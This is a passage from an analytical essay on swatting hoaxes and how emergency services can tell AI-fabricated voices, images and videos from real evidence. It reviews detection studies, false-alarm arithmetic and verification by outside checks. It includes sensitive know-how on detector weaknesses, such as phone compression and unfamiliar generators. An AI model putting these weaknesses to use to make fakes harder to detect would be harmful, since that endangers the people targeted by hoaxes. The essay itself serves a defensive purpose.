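Dispatchers differ from the volunteers in these experiments, though. They are required to send somebody, so they can't raise their threshold for sending officers as a radiologist can raise hers for reporting a tumour. They can also question the caller or ring the school, which increases their sensitivity, while a volunteer has only the image. Most American emergency centres get between one and five swatting calls a year, whereas volunteers see hundreds of images without a target in an afternoon. A hoax every few months is unlikely to have the same effect. If hoaxes became a hundred times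 as common, the comparison would be much closer.

Even when police have a duty to respond, the quality of their response can slip. Police went to the Hipercor supermarket after ETA's warnings but searched it badly. Officers who expect a hoax might likewise drive more slowly or go no further than the front office. Nobody appears to have measured whether police search less carefully after a run of hoaxes, although body cameras and dispatch records would make this fairly easy to study.

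The laboratory results probably apply best to people who read one message after another and can close a case without sending anyone to the scene, such as tip-line staff, social media moderators and teams that assess threatening letters. Their managers could require them to make one quick outside check, such as a call to the local police, before closing a specific threat to life. For dispatchers, regular drills that realistically simulate genuine emergencies resemble the one remedy that worked for Wolfe's volunteers. But those volunteers also raised more false alarms, which for a police force could mean more officers arriving with their weapons drawn at a school where there is no threat.

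## Can fabricated evidence be told from real evidence?

An assessor who expects a hoax may still change her mind when she receives a photograph of the bomb or hears gunfire over the phone. How much weight she should give such evidence depends on how hard it is to fake. AI has made some kinds of evidence far easier to fake and others hardly easier.

| Evidence | What AI can now produce | Check that remains |
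|---|---|---|
| Text | A fluent, detailed letter in any major language | Whether its claims are true, and who could have known them |
| Voice | A stranger's voice, or a copy of a particular person's | Ringing the supposed speaker on a number already on file |
| Image or video | A realistic scene with a real person in it | Looking at the place itself |
| Several witnesses | Many callers or accounts with matching stories | Finding a witness the sender didn't supply |
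| Laboratory data | Plausible tables, charts and gene sequences | Testing a sample |
| Physical material | None, though an AI agent might pay someone to obtain it | Testing it and tracing where it came from |

Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries at Berkeley, says in The New York Times' *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025) that a single profile picture is now enough to put a real person into a fake image. Cloning a voice takes less than a minute of recorded speech.

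Anyone can fabricate letters, recordings, pictures and laboratory results, because all of them can be made as computer files. A hoaxer who claims to have a virus can attach a table of test results or a gene sequence copied from a public database, and an expert who finds no mistakes in it still can't tell whether the sender has the virus. A physical sample is harder to fake because a laboratory can test it, as New York's did with its powders.

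Extra witnesses help only if the hoaxer didn't supply them. A dispatcher gets better evidence from phoning a caretaker she picks from the school's staff list than from six incoming calls that may all come from one machine.

### What listeners can hear

In the largest listening test so far, people had become worse at recognising real voices but hardly worse at recognising fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people heard one clip at a time and judged it real or fake. Players recognised 64 per cent of the real voices, down from 73 per cent in a 2021 version of the game, and 71 per cent of the fakes, also down from 73 per cent.

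This gives some support to the worry that dispatchers will disbelieve real callers, but the figure won't apply directly to them. Half the clips in the game were fake, while almost none of a dispatcher's callers are, so dispatchers have much less reason to be suspicious. Some of the real recordings were also new in 2026 and may have been harder to judge. Detection of fakes also changed more than the stable overall result suggests, because the game included many older speech generators. Players recognised only 61 per cent of fakes from commercial services, which hoaxers can easily use.

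A much smaller experiment came closer to a hoax call. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had AI voices and two human speakers read the same scam scripts, in calm and urgent versions. The 22 listeners were right 37.5 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The exact figure means little with so few listeners and speakers, but the listeners' reasons are more informative. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI voices had. Some of the FBI's cues for spotting swatters are similar, such as a caller who seems to be reading or stays oddly calm.

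Impersonating a specific person seems to be even more effective. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners mistook a clone for the person it copied about 80 per cent of the time, although they recognised AI voices as artificial about 60 per cent of the time. A hoaxer who clones a head teacher's voice might therefore be more convincing than one who pretends to be a passer-by.

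Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* and found that accuracy was between 60 and 80 per cent in many of them. In their own experiment, 30 people generally did no worse when they had a light memory task to do while listening. That task was much less demanding than the work of a dispatcher who has a screaming caller and three other lines waiting.

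Training has helped only a little. Müller and Choong's players, who were shown the answer each time, got 67 per cent right in their first five rounds and 71 per cent after more than 15, then stopped improving. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make their answers more accurate. Dispatchers would also find it hard to practise on the job, because they may never find out whether a voice was synthetic, even though they usually learn soon that a call was a hoax.

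### What software can hear

Müller and Choong built the detector used in their game and trained it partly on their own data. It was right 94.5 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 84 per cent on voices from generators based on language models. The clips it was tested on had not passed through a telephone network.

Telephones compress speech, which removes some of the traces that detectors rely on. Researchers often measure a detector's performance by its equal error rate, the error rate when the detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) built a detector from 36 measurements of a voice. Its error rate was 9.5 per cent on clean recordings from familiar generators and 23.5 per cent on unfamiliar generators with various kinds of phone and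 internet compression. The error rate of a version with only four measurements, all of the voice's lowest resonance, rose less, from 17 to 23 per cent, mainly because it was higher to begin with.

Compression can also make real speech sound fake to a detector. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), one detector's error rate on recordings from the internet rose from 8 to 25 per cent after heavy compression. Detectors trained on speech rebuilt by compression software learned to associate signs of compression with fakery. Such a detector would probably mistake a frightened caller on a bad line for a fake.

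Old training data are another weakness. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), nine of 11 free detectors scored between 48 and 63 per cent on current fakes, and one of the nine labelled every clip as fake. Most free detectors learned from fakes made with systems from 2018 or earlier, which is a plausible explanation for the scores, although Neural Defend has a rival product to promote.

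The best test of voice detectors for telephone use comes from Microsoft. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, had 80 people act out genuine and fraudulent calls to a bank, using speech generators of their choice. The researchers set each detector so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of real voices as fake. At that setting, the detector they judged best overall caught 88 per cent of fakes fed directly into the phone and 76 per cent of fakes played through a loudspeaker. It had been trained on fakes that had passed through phone calls, which improved detection more than using a larger model did.

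### A 1 per cent error on an emergency line

Suppose an emergency centre installs a detector with those results. The centre takes 100,000 calls a year, and five are hoaxes with synthetic voices. Five is a high guess, since most centres in the 2026 swatting survey reported one to five swatting calls of any kind. The detector catches 88 per cent of the synthetic voices and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real ones.

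| Calls the detector checks | Synthetic hoaxes | Hoaxes flagged | Real callers flagged | Share of flags that are hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 5 | 4.4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| All 100,000, with 100 times as many hoaxes | 500 | 440 | 995 | 31% |
| Only the 200 that report a shooting or bomb | 5 | 4.4 | 2 | 69% |

If the detector checks every call, it flags about three real callers a day, or some 227 for each hoax. Even if each flag added only 30 seconds of questions, 1,000 people a year would wait longer for help, including a few who were with someone who had stopped breathing.

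Checking only reports of shootings and bombs makes a flag much more likely to be correct, but the two real callers it wrongly flags are then reporting a shooting or a bomb. A flag could reasonably prompt a second dispatcher to call the school while officers are on their way, but it couldn't justify keeping the officers at the station.

A synthetic voice doesn't prove that a call is a hoax, because people who can't speak may use a speech synthesiser to call for help. Hoaxers can also use their own voices.

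*Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an audit of six detectors in which real male voices set off more false alarms than real female ones. To use invented figures, a centre whose detector has an average false-alarm rate of 1 per cent might be wrongly flagging 1.5 per cent of men and 0.5 per cent of women. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) cites an experiment in which separate thresholds for men and women cut the gap in false alarms by 54 to 75 per cent. In this example, that would leave a gap of 0.25 to 0.46 percentage points, and the software would have to guess each caller's sex before applying the threshold.

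Some companies deal with doubtful cases by declining to give a verdict. When NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* tested three detectors on 84 clips in 2024, one misclassified 20. Its maker then changed how it interpreted the scores, which cut the errors to five but left 32 clips marked "inconclusive". A dispatcher who gets no verdict on more than a third of calls often knows no more than she did before using the detector.

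### Pictures and video

People can no longer reliably recognise AI video by its appearance. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed an estimated 118 student volunteers muted five-second clips of people speaking in public. The volunteers recognised 53 per cent of the fakes from seven recent generators, compared with 70 to 75 per cent of the fakes in two other recent collections. They correctly identified 76 per cent of the real videos as real.

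The most convincing clips came from one free generator when it started from a frame of real footage. Viewers could not distinguish these clips from real videos, calling 25 per cent of the clips and 24 per cent of the real videos fake. Longer clips with sound might be easier to identify as fake.

Detection software also did poorly on the same videos. One way to score a detector is by how often it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, where guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector's score fell from 94 per cent on an older collection to 50 per cent on the new one, where the best of the nine detectors scored 70 per cent.

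Retraining sometimes helped, but unpredictably. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on videos from one free generator, and it then scored at least 93 per cent on videos from three commercial generators it had never been trained on. On a fourth, its score stayed at 70 per cent. Retraining it on videos from a second free generator hardly changed its average score, and using videos from a third lowered it.

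*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) reported that commercial image detectors also vary widely, with false-alarm rates from under 3 per cent to 58 per cent. An agency that bought one without testing it might therefore do worse than with no tool.

Human specialists still identify fakes better than automated detectors, largely because they look beyond the picture. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected suspected fakes that people had flagged online during 2024. Free detectors that had been almost perfect on older tests did little better than guessing on these items, and commercial detectors did better but fell short of forensic analysts. To decide what was fake, the team looked for visual flaws, searched for each item's original source and checked whether that source was trustworthy. Even so, reviewers disagreed on 7 to 9 per cent of a sample, and tracing sources this way takes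 more time than a dispatcher has.

### How people checked three real fakes

On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online. One account that had posted it said after 11 minutes that there seemed to be no evidence of an attack, and local authorities had refuted the story within 20 minutes, according to Kertscher (2023), in *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked*. Some people may have believed it for longer. Marcelo (2023), of the Associated Press, reports that the image appeared to spread widely soon after the stock market opened at 9.30, and that the county fire department posted its denial just before 10.30. The S&P 500 share index fell by 0.3 per cent, and the dip lasted ten minutes, according to The New Arab's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*.

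The Pentagon's police and the fire department both denied the explosion, and both could check whether one had happened. Farid pointed to an irregular fence and to grass that merged into concrete as signs of fabrication, but generators have improved since then. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, gave a more lasting reason for doubt, which was that nobody else had posted a picture or claimed to have seen the explosion (NPR, 2023). A real explosion beside such a busy building would have had many witnesses.

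The Russian broadcaster RT and a blue-tick account impersonating Bloomberg News both appeared to support the fake Pentagon image, but they were only repeating it, so neither corroborated it. A fake about the Pentagon is also easy to refute, because the Pentagon has its own police force and a name everyone recognises. If a hoaxer posted a picture of a bomb in an unidentified car park, no fire chief would know that it was his job to deny it.

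The New York Times reported that AI-generated videos of supposed home invasions led residents around the United States to call the police in 2025. These pranks get past most checks on callers because the caller is sincere and frightened, with a real voice, phone and address. A resident who is at work can't look around the room to see that there is no intruder. The best question for a dispatcher to ask may be whether the caller saw the intruder in person or in a video that someone sent.

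In September 2023 a man posted a three-minute TikTok video in which an animated figure killed a woman with a hatchet and a gun. The video named Judge Jennifer Johnson of Florida and described her divorce, her children, and where she lived and worked. According to The 19th's *‘Not a way to live’* (2025), Johnson said at a forum of judges that she reported it at once to the FBI, the sheriff and the state police, and was told that the ones who bark don't usually bite. By her account, the police did not take the threat seriously for five months. A court convicted the man in November 2024, and he received the maximum sentence of 15 years.

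The 19th describes the video as AI-made, while the New York Times says it most likely came from a character-design tool in the game Grand Theft Auto 5. How the video was made hardly matters for judging the danger, since nobody could have mistaken the animation for footage of a real murder. The police needed to know who had made it and whether he was preparing to attack. Someone who has published a judge's address should not be left unidentified for months, even though most people who make threats never carry them out.

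### Asking someone who is there

The Public Safety Threat Alliance's advice to ring a school administrator works against a fake voice, a fake video and a recording of gunfire alike, because the administrator can look down the corridor. Suppose a report of a shooting has a 1 in 100 chance of being true. If it is false, the administrator says that all is well 95 per cent of the time. If it is true, she is at the far end of the building and wrongly says so 5 per cent of the time. An all-clear then lowers the chance of a real shooting to

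0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95),

or about 1 in 1,900.

That is a big reduction from one phone call. But in the earlier example, where a response cost $50,000 and the potential loss was $100 million, responding was worthwhile if the chance of a real threat was above 1 in 2,000. A dispatcher should therefore still send someone. She could reasonably send two officers to look, and tell them about her doubts, instead of sending a heavily armed team.

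I made up the error rates in that example, and no centre seems to have published real ones. The call also takes time, although another dispatcher can make it while the officers drive. At night nobody may answer, and during a real attack staff may be hiding with their phones switched off, so an unanswered call shouldn't count as an all-clear.

A hoaxer might imitate the administrator too, so the centre needs to ring a number it already holds. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that close friends and relatives would be harder to fool than strangers, but its listeners didn't know the people whose voices they heard. Most dispatchers won't know the administrator well either.

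Live cameras let a dispatcher check a caller's claims directly. When a swatter used simulated gunfire to suggest a shooter in the car park of a high school in Washington state, the school locked down for 20 minutes. A camera on the car park might have shown sooner that there was no shooter. A view of an empty corridor is weaker evidence about what is happening behind a classroom door, and schools may have good privacy reasons for not giving the police a permanent view inside. The footage also has to come from the school's own cameras, because a video supplied by the caller is not independent evidence.

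### Checking the caller and the caller's history

Call-handling software can compare the place a caller describes with the phone's location data, according to an article in Contact Center Pipeline. Its author works for Intrado, a supplier of emergency call systems, and gives no figures for how many hoaxes this catches. *CallShield* (2026) proposes authenticating callers through the call's audio.

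Either method can at best establish who or where the caller is, so the residents who believed the intruder videos would have passed any such check. A mismatch is a good reason to ask more questions, but a real report may come from another city, for example from a mother whose son has just texted her from a locked classroom. Requiring every caller to authenticate would also shut out people with borrowed phones.

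With a shared database of hoaxes, a dispatcher could learn within seconds what neighbouring counties found out by sending police. Contact Center Pipeline recommends that each state set up such a database. It would have gaps at first, because counties often run their emergency lines independently and many centres in the survey didn't report hoaxes to anyone outside. Similarly, many jurisdictions don't have to report threats against state and county judges to a central database, according to The 19th.

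A match can also mislead, because swatters fake other people's numbers and return to the same victims. If the database marks a victim's address as a hoax location, police may be slow to come when she needs them. It is safer to use an entry to warn officers not to burst in with weapons drawn, and to let investigators connect the cases afterwards. I don't know of any before-and-after measurement of such a database, though a state that built one could easily record how often it found a link before officers arrived.

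### Sorting calls and messages by machine

New Orleans has used AI to sort some emergency calls since autumn 2023. *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), published by the city's emergency communications agency, OPCD, describes the system's narrow limits. The system answers only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a car crash that responders already know about. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes" sends the call back to the queue for a human. Callers who say yes can hang up, or stay on the line if they are involved or have new information.

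The agency says its compliance team has audited the system heavily, but it publishes no error rate. The design is sensible because a mistake usually means a human takes the call after all, and because the system removes only duplicate calls about an event that is already known. Filtering out hoaxes would be much riskier, since the software would have to decide that an event had never happened, and a mistake could leave someone without help.

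Tools for ordinary phone calls aren't accurate enough for emergency calls. *Robocalls* (2026) describes an assistant that intercepts calls and asks callers to identify themselves, with about 93 per cent accuracy. At that rate it would make 7,000 mistakes on 100,000 emergency calls, though the same accuracy may be excellent for somebody tired of spam. Software that analyses what callers say must also work while they are still talking.

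A program has more time to screen emails, and handling them without one can be worse. Carroll Kelly, a judge in Miami, received tens of thousands of emails within a few hours, which stopped her court's work. Staff had to delete them all, and she told the same forum as Johnson that she had "no idea which emails I missed". A program that grouped near-identical messages might have left a few hundred for staff to read. If AI had varied the wording, the program could have grouped the messages by sending server instead.

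### Do checkers gain as much as hoaxers?

When the file is the only evidence, AI seems to have helped hoaxers more than the people checking for fakes. A hoaxer can pick the newest generator and retry without penalty until the result sounds right. A detector has to handle bad phone lines and every generator, including those released after it was trained. If it is to screen every emergency call, it also has to keep false alarms far below 1 per cent.

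AI helps checkers more when they use it to find evidence outside the message. It can transcribe calls from many counties and detect the same gunfire in the background of several. It can also suggest questions or find the number of a school's night caretaker. A hoaxer can vary the gunfire, but a better voice model doesn't let him control what the school's cameras show or what its caretaker reports.

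Most of these gains have yet to be demonstrated. A fair test would give the new tools to some dispatchers but not others, then present both groups with a mix of simulated hoaxes and simulated real emergencies. It would record how many hoaxes they spotted and how long they took to send help. Counting only the hoaxes spotted would make a tool look good even if it made dispatchers doubt everyone.
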